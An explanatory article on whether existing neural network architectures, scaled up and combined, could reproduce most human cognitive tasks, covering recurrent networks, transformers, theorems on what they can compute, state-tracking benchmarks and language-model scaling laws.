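# Could existing neural network architectures, scaled up and combined, reproduce most human cognitive tasks?

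## The claim and the networks it refers to

An artificial neural network is a computer program that calculates with many simple, interconnected units. Numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another, and a training procedure adjusts them using examples. These networks recognise faces, transcribe speech, write text and play board games. Some researchers think existing kinds of network already provide every part needed for most human mental abilities. In their view, the remaining work is to make the parts larger, alter them where they fall short, and connect them. If they are right, building a machine with roughly human abilities mainly takes engineering and money, and doesn't require a discovery about how intelligence works.

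The claim appeared in brief in a 2017 online exchange. A sceptic argued that machine learning had reproduced what people do without effort, such as recognising an object, but not deliberate thinking or awareness. The sceptic thought neural networks were always in the condition of people with blindsight, who can guess the place of a light much better than chance while sincerely denying that they see anything. Another participant replied that machine-learning researchers had by then tried all the parts of intelligence, including deliberate thinking, but that no attempt had been large enough, or well enough integrated with the others, to produce anything like a person.

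Another participant thought it nearly absurd to say that anyone had tried to build thinking, and asked why the list of parts should be considered complete. The advocate responded with an example, a network that answered questions about pictures, but the two sides disagreed about whether it reasoned. The critic also objected to the claim that the parts "only" need joining, because it treats joining them as a routine job that the market will take care of. The critic argued that deciding how the parts should fit together is a separate design problem, one level above designing the parts. Another contributor did not expect a neat theory to settle the matter, arguing that thinking probably works for many messy reasons and that engineers may well build it before anyone understands it, as they did with perception.

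Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, already had a term for a similar idea. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine with the breadth of human ability, and "prosaic AGI" is AGI built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. The 2016 argument for taking prosaic AGI seriously rested on the modest claim that its chance was more than 10 per cent. The reasons given were that no convincing argument ruled it out and that, over thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with programs that depended on a theory of thinking. A later essay, *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, describes "prosaic alignment" as the most popular paradigm in AI alignment.

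Prosaic AGI is the broader of the two ideas, since a single enormous network would qualify without being combined with others. In both, what counts as "existing" depends on the date. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was only months old at the time of the 2017 exchange. A defender in 2026 can draw on more architectures than a defender could then, so the claim gets easier to defend with every invention. A fair test has to specify the date by which an architecture must have existed.

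### Four premises

It helps to take the claim apart, because evidence for one piece of it can leave the rest untouched.

The representation premise is that, for each human ability, some setting of the weights in a known architecture would produce that ability. An architecture is the plan by which a network's units connect. The training premise is that training at a large but affordable scale finds such a setting. Training can fail to find a good setting even when one exists, just as chess players can miss a winning move.

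The modification premise holds that familiar kinds of changes will supply the abilities that plain networks lack even at scale. If every later invention counts as a modification, no failure could count against the claim. A workable rule is to call a change a modification if it rearranges operations that engineers already use, and a new idea if it depends on a previously unknown principle. This rule is still hard to apply in practice. For example, attention, an operation explained below, was first added to recurrent networks and later replaced the recurrence.

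The last premise, the joining premise, is that separate parts can exchange information and share control well enough to act as one system. This is the premise the 2017 critic attacked.

If each of the four premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the whole claim would have about a 41 per cent chance. The premises are surely not independent. For example, if a single network learned most abilities together, the premise that networks can be combined would hardly be needed. But the calculation shows how a claim can be less likely than any of its premises, even when each premise sounds likely.

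Advocates often cite the brain as an existence proof, since a network of cells, grown from a genome of limited length and then shaped by experience, performs every task in question. This supports the idea that no magic ingredient is missing. It gives weaker support to the representation premise, because a brain cell is more complicated than an artificial unit, and almost none to the training premise, because engineers don't train networks by evolution or childhood. One argument in the 2017 discussion was that evolution took very long to produce a monkey's brain and comparatively little time to get from there to thinking, so deliberate thought may be a small addition. The same history can also support the opposite view, because the design work may have happened during that first long period, and engineers would have to repeat it.

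How much work combining the networks would take depends on how much of the mind is innate. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that defends general learning, contrasts two clusters of theory. According to "evolved modularity", much of the mind's machinery is innate, and learning mostly adjusts it and fills it with data. According to the other cluster, which the essay says is more popular in computational neuroscience, the mind's abilities come mostly from general learning. If evolved modularity is right, the brain is a reason to doubt that existing networks can simply be combined, but if the general-learning view is right, it is a reason to keep training them.

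### Units, weights and training

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f. A common choice for f leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With weights 2 and −4, the inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the unit outputs 2. The inputs 3 and 2 give 6 − 8 = −2, so it outputs 0. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The function f is essential because without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

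Training starts from more or less random weights and improves them by gradient descent. The smallest possible network has a single weight w, which turns an input x into the output wx. If the right answer for x = 2 is 6 and w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as w changes, which here is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. It is negative, so a slightly larger w would lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent raises w to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the error to 5.76. A second step gives w = 2.28 and an error of about 2.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, the correct value, without anyone having programmed in the rule "multiply by three".

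Large networks use gradient descent to adjust billions of weights at once. Backpropagation calculates how the error changes with each weight by passing the error backwards through the layers. Engineers have to choose the number that gradient descent improves, which may be the error in guessing the next word of a text or may come from a reward for winning a game.

A convolutional network applies this machinery to images. Each of its filters is a small set of weights that looks at one patch of the picture, its receptive field, and the network slides the same filter across the whole picture. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0, 1, moved along a row of brightness values 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, gives 0, 5, 5, 0. It responds only where dark meets light, so it detects an edge wherever the edge is. According to the Stanford text *Course Notes*, a layer for recognising objects might have 100 or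 more such filters. The text presents convolutional networks, recurrent networks and plain layers of units as Lego bricks for building larger architectures. This comparison already contains much of the 2017 claim, although networks do not always fit together as easily as Lego bricks.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

Speech, text and movement arrive in sequence, and what came earlier often decides what a later item means. A recurrent network deals with this by reading a sequence step by step and carrying a fixed-size list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In its basic form the rule is

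h_t = f(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

where x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state after that step, and W and U are grids of weights. W governs how the old state enters the new one, and U how the input does. The network uses the same W and U at every step, which lets it handle sequences of any length. IEEE's *Recurrent neural networks*, a reference page from the engineers' association, contrasts this with a feedforward network, which turns an input of fixed size into an output in one pass.

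In a simple example, the hidden state is a single number, W = 0.5, U = 1, h_0 = 0, and f is the function described above. The inputs are 4 and then 2.

Step 1: h_1 = f(0.5 × 0 + 1 × 4) = 4

Step 2: h_2 = f(0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2) = 4

In the reverse order, 2 and then 4, the hidden state goes to 2 and then to 0.5 × 2 + 4 = 5. The same two inputs produce a different final state, so the state carries some information about order. It also loses some, because the sequence 0, 4 ends at 4, just as 4, 2 does, and from then on the network processes the two sequences identically. A real network has hundreds or thousands of numbers in its hidden state, so it can store far more, but its capacity is still fixed.

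The example shows a second weakness. Because W is 0.5, the trace of an input halves at every step, and an input of 4 contributes only about 0.004 after ten steps. If W were 1.5, the trace would instead grow to about 230. Training involves the same repeated multiplication as it passes the error backwards through the steps, so a basic recurrent network has trouble learning that something early in a sequence matters much later. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory, or LSTM, in 1997 to address this problem. *Recurrent Neural Networks* (Magnuson, 2025) explains that each unit in an LSTM has a memory cell and a set of gates. The gates control how much the unit takes in from outside, how much weight it gives to what the cell already holds, and how strong its output is. The network learns when to open and close them. If the gates shut out new input and preserve the old content,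 the cell still holds its 4 after ten steps, or after a hundred. Different units can therefore specialise in short or long stretches of time.

According to The Decision Lab's *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a transformer takes in an entire sequence at once, rather than in order as a recurrent network does, and uses attention to pick out what matters. For each position in the sequence, learned weights produce three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of one position with the keys of the others, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. Suppose two earlier words have the values 10 and 20, and their keys match the current query with scores of 2.2 and 0. The usual conversion raises e to each score, which gives about 9 and 1, and so proportions of 0.9 and 0.1. The position receives 0.9 × 10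 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, mostly from the word that matched.

In this scheme, the network can access a word a thousand places back as easily as the last one. However, it has to keep information about every position and compare each with the others, whereas a recurrent network carries forward only its hidden state.

### What it would mean to reproduce an ability

Contributors to the 2017 discussion disagreed about whether a machine's inner workings matter. One argued that they do not, because two systems that give the same output for every input are functionally equivalent even if their algorithms differ. He added that every function has infinitely many algorithms, since adding 1 to the result and subtracting it again makes a new one. He also argued that programs that see, recognise speech or play Go had succeeded without copying the way people do these things. An opponent replied that the human way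 of solving problems is known to be very general, so a machine that solves a problem in a similar way, and about as well, is more likely to be general too. The first contributor asked what makes two algorithms "similar", but got no definition.

He was right that systems that give the same output for every input behave identically, whatever goes on inside them. But a test covers only hundreds or thousands of inputs. A program that looks up products in a table matches a program that multiplies until somebody asks for a product outside the table. Knowledge of the inner process is one of the few guides to what a system will do on untested inputs, so the opponent's point is more useful for judging real networks, even without a sharp definition of similarity.

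"The same output" is also ambiguous, and so the word "reproduce" needs three meanings rather than two.

A performance match means that a system does a task as well as people do. A behaviour match means that it makes the same choices and errors as people, with the same timing. A mechanism match means that it reaches its output by the process the brain uses. A pocket calculator exceeds human performance at adding long numbers, but it does not match human behaviour, because it never forgets to carry a digit and does not slow down as the numbers grow. It does not match the brain's mechanism either. A system could also copy people's choices and errors closely but produce them by a process not known to occur in the brain.

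People differ in how they want a network to match human performance. An employer who needs recordings transcribed cares about the number of errors, while a psychologist may care more about which errors they are. Magnuson mentions fairly simple LSTM models of human speech recognition that work on real speech. A model of that kind can be valuable to science even when a commercial transcription program is far more accurate. Much of the confusion about whether networks "do what people do" comes from answering a question about one kind of match as if it were about another. Awareness, which worried the sceptic of 2017, is a separate matter, and blindsight shows that some performance can survive without it.

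### Which tasks count

"Most human cognitive tasks" has no definite meaning without a list of what human cognition includes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, contains one based on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Its taxonomy has ten faculties, of which eight are building blocks and two (problem solving and social cognition) are composites that use several of the others together.

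| Faculty | What it covers | Some of its sub-abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting sensory information | Judging depth, following speech, reading |
| Generation | Producing outputs | Speaking, moving a body, operating a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on part of a scene, a thought or a task | Ignoring distractions, noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Forming concepts, learning by watching others |
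| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Facts, past events, remembering a planned errand |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, analogy, finding the best explanation |
| Metacognition | Knowing and steering one's own thinking | Judging one's confidence, noticing one's errors |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Planning, suppressing a habit, switching tasks |
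| Problem solving | Finding solutions within a domain | Everyday physics, devising scientific hypotheses |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding suitably | Inferring beliefs, cooperating, negotiating |

In this table, "attention" means the psychological faculty. Transformers use an operation with the same name, but whether that operation provides the faculty remains to be determined.

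Burnell and colleagues deliberately ask what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so, a distinction they take from the vision scientist David Marr. Their framework therefore measures whether a system matches human performance. The ten faculties exclude speed of response, because it depends partly on hardware, and what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Burnell and colleagues mention touch and smell only briefly. They present the framework as a starting point and describe it as a "hypothesis" that these ten faculties capture the key abilities.

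Burnell and colleagues propose an evaluation in three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks, with several formats and levels of difficulty for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible and stay private, so that the system cannot have been trained on the answers, and an independent party should check both tasks and results. Second, testers give the same tasks to people, with the same instructions and tools. The suggested sample is a demographically representative group of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school or its equivalent. Third, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten figures instead of a single score.

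They think a system below the human median in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further scrutiny before concluding anything from that.

The middle standard is harder to meet than it sounds. If people's scores on the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. Real scores tend to correlate, so the share must be larger, but many capable adults would still fall below the median in at least one faculty. A system could fall short of this profile and still do most of what a typical person does. The profile is therefore useful for locating gaps, but it is a rather strict reading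 of "most human cognitive tasks".

The protocol also has practical problems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so a system may already have been exposed to them. A test may also measure something other than the faculty it is meant to measure, and the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task.

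They also decided to test whole systems, including built-in tools and modules, because the parts of a commercial product are often secret and hard to separate. The drawback is that the score then depends on the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools and what it sees at each step. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A system that looks up a historical date on the internet has shown that it can search, but its memory for history hasn't been tested. They have no general solution and want testers to decide how to handle this for each task, but they always require that the people in the baseline study have the same tools as the machine.

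## What recurrent networks and transformers can compute

The representation premise is that some setting of the weights in a known architecture would produce each human ability. Mathematicians can study it without training any network, by working out what the best possible weights could achieve. Their best-known result is so favourable to the premise that the result's assumptions deserve a close look.

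### A network that can compute anything

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape. Given enough time, it can calculate anything that any known computer can. In 1992 Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine. If thinking is a form of computation, then some recurrent network could think.

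According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), the theorem assumes that the weights are fractions, that each unit can hold a number to any precision, and that the network can take as many steps as the simulated machine needs.

The proof uses unlimited precision to store a whole stack in one unit. A stack is a pile of symbols in which only the top one is accessible. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the unit stores the stack as a fraction, in which the top symbol is the number of quarters, the next the number of sixteenths, and so on. A stack that reads 1, 0, 1 from the top down becomes 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 0.265625. To put another 1 on top, the network divides this number by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 0.31640625. To remove that 1, it subtracts 1/4 and multiplies by 4. Units already calculate weighted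 sums like these. Two stacks can replace a tape, because one can hold everything to the left of the machine's current position and the other everything to the right.

In this scheme each symbol takes two bits of the unit's value. A 32-bit number can therefore hold 16 symbols, and a tape of a million symbols needs a unit accurate to two million bits. Real networks usually work with 16 or 32 bits. They also take a fixed number of steps for each input, whereas the theorem sets no limit on the number of steps.

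Under the realistic limits of finite precision and a constant number of operations per symbol, however, a basic recurrent network can recognise only the regular languages, according to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023). These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can detect.

A laptop is also a machine with a fixed number of internal states, since its memory is finite. A hidden state of 1,000 numbers with 16 binary digits each has 2^16,000 possible values, far more than any task could use. We therefore learn little about human abilities from either result, because the 1992 theorem assumes a memory that nobody can build and the limit on realistic networks applies to every physical computer. The 1992 proof also leaves the training premise open, because its weights are constructed mathematically rather than learned. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022)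 point out in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* that gradient descent cannot search all possible weights.

It is more useful to ask how much memory a task needs and how the computation grows with input length. Recurrent networks and transformers have opposite strengths in these respects.

### Tracking five cups

A conjuror lines up five different cups, A to E, and exchanges them two at a time.

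Start: A B C D E

Swap positions 1 and 3: C B A D E

Swap positions 3 and 5: C B E D A

Swap positions 2 and 4: C D E B A

The order of the swaps matters. If the conjuror made the first two in the opposite order, the row after those two swaps would be E B A D C instead of C B E D A. Researchers call this kind of task state tracking. Following who holds what in a story, or a variable's value in a running program, can take the same form.

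Five cups have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to record the current one. A recurrent network with suitable weights keeps the arrangement in its hidden state and updates it as it reads each swap, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the number of swaps.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all positions at once. It could combine the swaps in pairs, with one layer merging the first swap with the second and the third with the fourth, the next layer merging those results, and so on. Ten layers can combine 1,024 swaps and twenty can combine about a million, but for any fixed number of layers, some lists of swaps are too long.

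Some tracking tasks have a shortcut that needs the same few layers for sequences of any length. For example, to find out whether a light is on after many flips of its switch, a network only needs to count the flips and check whether the total is odd or even. It can count them all at once because their order doesn't matter. Nobody knows such a shortcut for tracking five cups, and there is good reason to think that none exists.

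The reason comes from the theory of circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. NC1 includes TC0 and allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairwise method. Tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is one of the hardest problems in NC1, in the sense that if it were in TC0, every other problem in NC1 would be too. Most experts believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but no one has proved it.

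Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to point to any position in the text. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the five cups through lists of every length. (With four cups the argument fails, because the rearrangements of four objects break down into steps that resemble counting.)

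The limit seems to come from parallel processing, which also made transformers successful. Transformers process all positions at once, so engineers can train them quickly on enormous amounts of text, but this leaves few steps that depend on earlier steps. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They note that the proof applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a large transformer may still handle every length that comes up in practice. The proof also doesn't cover a transformer that reads its own output back in.

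Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that two leading state-space designs, S4 and Mamba, are also confined to TC0, even though they carry a hidden state from step to step. S4 applies the same transformation at every step, whatever the input. Mamba's transformation depends on the input, but it multiplies each number in the state separately, so it cannot swap two of them.

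They also trained networks on three tasks, each with 60 possible states, and recorded how many layers each network needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy. The first task is as hard as the five cups. In the second, order also matters, but the steps break down into counting. The third is addition on a 60-hour clock. A recurrent network with one layer learned all three tasks at every sequence length they tried. On the first two tasks, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. TC0 circuits can solve the second task, so the theorem cannot explain why these architectures needed more layers for it. Either they can represent less than TC0 allows, or training does not find the solution.

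### Copying a thousand digits

Transformers have the advantage over recurrent networks in copying, though. A random decimal digit carries about 3.32 bits of information, so 1,000 of them carry about 3,322. Suppose a recurrent network's hidden state holds 3,000 bits. Strings of 1,000 digits then outnumber the possible hidden states, so many different strings must leave the network in the same state. From then on it produces the same output for all of them, and that output is correct for at most one. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to prove that the share of random strings the network copies correctly can't exceed the number of possible states divided by the number of possible strings, which here is about one in 2^322.

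A transformer can copy a string of digits by looking each one up in the original. If it has just written 7 3 9, attention can find where 7 3 9 occurs in the original and retrieve the next digit. This works as long as the run it searches for occurs only once. If the string has 1,000 random digits and the transformer searches for the last ten it wrote, the chance of a repeated run is below one in 10,000. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy this way, and that its size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

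The drawback of attention is that it needs more memory as the text gets longer. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a single layer of a model with about seven billion weights. For a text of about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), an ordinary attention layer stores 512 mebibytes. A layer of Gated DeltaNet, a modern linear recurrent network, stores 1.05 mebibytes regardless of the text's length.

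The theorem on copying only weakly constrains large recurrent networks. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 binary digits each could in principle hold more than 9,600 decimal digits. In practice, recurrent networks fail on much shorter strings. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba and an LSTM to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, and one transformer with a specially designed way of marking positions stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

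The difference also appeared when pretrained language models had to find a person's number in a made-up phone book. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models were generally slightly better than transformers of the same size at predicting ordinary text. So a model can predict text well on average and still be poor at recalling details.

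When the networks had to find an item in a sequence and report what followed it, their performance also depended on when they received the item to search for. Mamba and the LSTM did badly if it came at the end. If it came at the beginning, they generalized perfectly to longer sequences, because they could look for that item and ignore everything else, much as a person can when they hear the question before a lecture.

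### Fifteen tasks and five kinds of memory

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on fifteen tasks, which they arranged by the Chomsky hierarchy, a ranking of problems by the kind of memory they require. Problems at the bottom need only a fixed number of states, those higher up need a stack, and those higher still need a tape on which every cell is accessible. The training sequences had up to 40 symbols, and the test sequences had 41 to 500. Testing on longer sequences is a good way to tell whether a network has learned the rule or something that only works for short inputs.

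The study included the usual architectures, as well as recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. A network passed a task if its best training run got at least 90 per cent of the output symbols right on the longer sequences.

| Task (scores in per cent) | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
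| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Tasks passed, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

Guessing scores 20 per cent on sorting and 50 per cent on the other four tasks shown. The recurrent networks performed roughly as the theory predicts for their type of memory. The researchers examined the internal workings of a network with a stack and found that it stored an intermediate result at each opening bracket of a sum and retrieved it at the closing bracket, as a programmer would have designed it to do.

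The transformers passed only two tasks, and more training data did not help with the harder ones. They failed the others partly because a transformer needs an explicit signal for the position of each symbol, and in longer sequences these signals take values that never occurred in training.

Two differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap between the failure to write a string twice and the good copying in the study by Jelassi and colleagues. In the main tests of Delétang and colleagues, the networks could not read back what they had already written, so a transformer couldn't use its latest output to find its place. The strings also contained only two different symbols, so short runs repeated constantly. Conclusions about an architecture can therefore depend heavily on the test. Delétang and colleagues say that a failure means only that their training did not find working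 weights.

Gaudreault and Mao (2026), in *Parallel Recursive LSTM*, later used the same fifteen tasks to test a compromise. Their network merges neighbouring pieces of the sequence in pairs and keeps merging the results until one piece is left. The number of successive steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, so much of the work can run in parallel. The network passed six tasks, one more than an ordinary LSTM, but did worse than the LSTM on arithmetic with brackets. Gaudreault and Mao have tested it only on artificial tasks like these.

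### Giving recurrence back

Chain of thought can get a transformer around the limit on state tracking. If a model writes down the arrangement of the cups after every swap, it needs only the last line and the next swap to produce the next line, and a fixed number of layers can easily do that. The text then serves as the hidden state, and the model can continue for as long as it has room to write. With unlimited room, it could write out every step of a Turing machine in the same way. Merrill and Sabharwal exclude this case from their proof.

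Writing down the arrangements takes time, because the model has to write the lines one after another. A model whose layers can combine ten swaps could write down only every tenth arrangement, but the text would still have to grow with the list. The argument also concerns only what is possible. Whether a model writes down the right intermediate steps depends on its training, and a later section describes how developers train models to reason at length.

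Looped layers add steps without adding text. The network sends its results through the same block of layers several times before it answers. If each pass merges neighbouring swaps in pairs, ten passes cover 1,024 swaps. The number of passes has to increase with the length of the list, because a loop that always runs ten times is just a transformer with more layers and has the same kind of limit.

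Other researchers have repaired the recurrent networks that can train in parallel. DeltaNet, the basis of Gated DeltaNet, updates its state by the rule

new state = (I − β k kᵀ) × old state + new information

where I leaves the state as it is, k is a direction that depends on the current input, and β is a number. The rule finds how much of the old state lies along k and subtracts β times that part. With β = 1 it erases the part, and with β = 2 it reverses the part's sign. Early versions kept β between 0 and 1, so they could shrink or erase but not reverse. As *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) recounts, Grazzi and colleagues found that extending the range to 2 lets the network follow a light switch and combine rearrangements.

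For example, suppose two slots of the state contain 4 and 9, and k is (1, −1)/√2, the direction that measures the difference between them. The part of the state along k is (−2.5, 2.5). With β = 2, the rule subtracts this part twice, giving (4 + 5, 9 − 5) = (9, 4), so one step swaps two cups. Because each step is a matrix multiplication, a computer can group the steps in pairs and combine them in parallel during training.

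Theorists have since worked out what this small change allows. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) argues that, to tell odd from even, a network needs at least one layer that can both reverse signs and use the input to determine when. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that four layers of DeltaNet can simulate any weighted finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that calculates a number as it reads. In theory, a network can therefore train in parallel and still track the cups. Not every developer has adopted the change. Merrill and colleagues use the wider range in Olmo Hybrid, but they report that the language models Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 have the narrower one.

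*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) keeps the more powerful, nonlinear recurrent network but changes how it learns. A transformer first learns to compress the past into a memory that helps predict what comes next. The recurrent network then only has to learn how to get from each memory to the next, and it can train on all these steps in parallel. On simple stories and on images presented pixel by pixel, networks trained this way did better than those trained by ordinary backpropagation. These are small tasks, and the network needs further training before it can exceed the limits of the transformer it learned from.

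*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports the most thorough test so far of what such networks learn. Its benchmark, StateBench, has four levels of difficulty, based on what a program can do with a variable: set it once, overwrite it, add to its current value, or swap it with another variable. Networks with 275 million weights were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 such changes and then tested on sequences of up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet handled the first three levels at every length. Transformers learned to set and overwrite variables at the training lengths but were less accurate on longer sequences, and they never fully learned swaps even at the training lengths.

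On swaps, Gated DeltaNet with the wider range of β worked on sequences up to about ten times as long as those it was trained on. In theory, some setting of its weights works at any length, so the representation premise holds here, but training did not find such a setting.

Such proofs may not hold for networks running on real computers. Gated DeltaNet succeeded at the third level even with the narrower range of β, although an earlier proof seemed to rule out the simplest case, telling odd from even. That proof assumed exact arithmetic, but real computers round their numbers, and a network can use the rounding to keep track of odd and even.

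The benchmark also tested four commercial models from 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All of them did well when variables were only set or overwritten. On additions and swaps, they did no better than guessing once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Chain of thought could in principle let a model work through such a list step by step, but evidently it did not do so reliably. A model that wrote and ran a short program would have no difficulty, so the result is weak evidence about systems with such tools.

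### What this means for human tasks

People also have severe limits. Someone who hears 1,000 random digits once can repeat only the first few, and few people could follow thousands of swaps in their heads. Jelassi and colleagues remark that people have a very small memory for sequences but can translate whole novels if they can look back at the text. The theorems about transformers and recurrent networks concern inputs of unlimited length, on which an unaided person also fails.

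People can do much more with pencil and paper. Someone who writes down the arrangement after every swap can work through a list of any length, given patience. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk who works this way, with a limited mind and plenty of paper. A transformer with chain of thought similarly does limited computation at each step and writes down intermediate results. A network that combines recurrent and attention layers has both a compact running memory and a record it can consult. The representation premise would be false if people could do some task, with or without paper, that none of these architectures could represent, but the theorems do not establish that such a task exists.

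If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer that answers without intermediate text or extra passes cannot do everything that a person does by working step by step. This limit may not matter for most everyday tasks, because they involve few changes to track. It matters more for long programs, games and projects.

The comparison so far is about matching human performance, and it looks different if the goal is to match the brain's mechanisms. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* points out that no known animal consults its whole past at every step, as a transformer does, and that brains, like recurrent networks, compress their experience. As a result, a person who has read a long report usually remembers the gist but forgets the wording, while a transformer with the report in its input can quote a sentence from the third page.

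A published proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable concerns the training premise, and is a separate matter.

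## What training at larger scale has achieved

The training premise is that training at a large but affordable scale finds the weights needed for human abilities. Training can fail to find good weights even when they exist, as it did when Gated DeltaNet had trouble with long lists of swaps. The best quantitative evidence comes from language models, because researchers have trained hundreds of them at different sizes and measured the same quantity each time.

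That quantity is the loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 8 per cent gives a loss of about 2.53. Researchers average the loss over a long text, and a lower average means better predictions.

### A formula for the loss

A scaling law predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of training data. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

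L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from having only N weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to training runs.

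Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values, the formula gives the following predictions. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean).

| Weights | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Typical probability |
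|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 | 9.7% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2,000 billion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 | 14.2% |

A tenfold increase in size divides the size term by 10^0.3478, or about 2.2, and does not change the data term. Size and data therefore have to grow together, because by this formula even an infinitely large network trained on 20 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.173, which is higher than the loss in the third row.

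They also require much more computation. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the model in the third row needs a hundred times as much computation as the one in the first, and the model in the fourth needs a hundred times as much as the one in the third. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18. An ideal predictor would reach 16.2 per cent, so the room for improvement on this measure keeps shrinking.

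### How the formula has changed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the first influential scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss fell smoothly as model size, data and computation grew. Varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. This supported the view that scale matters more than clever design, at least among transformers.

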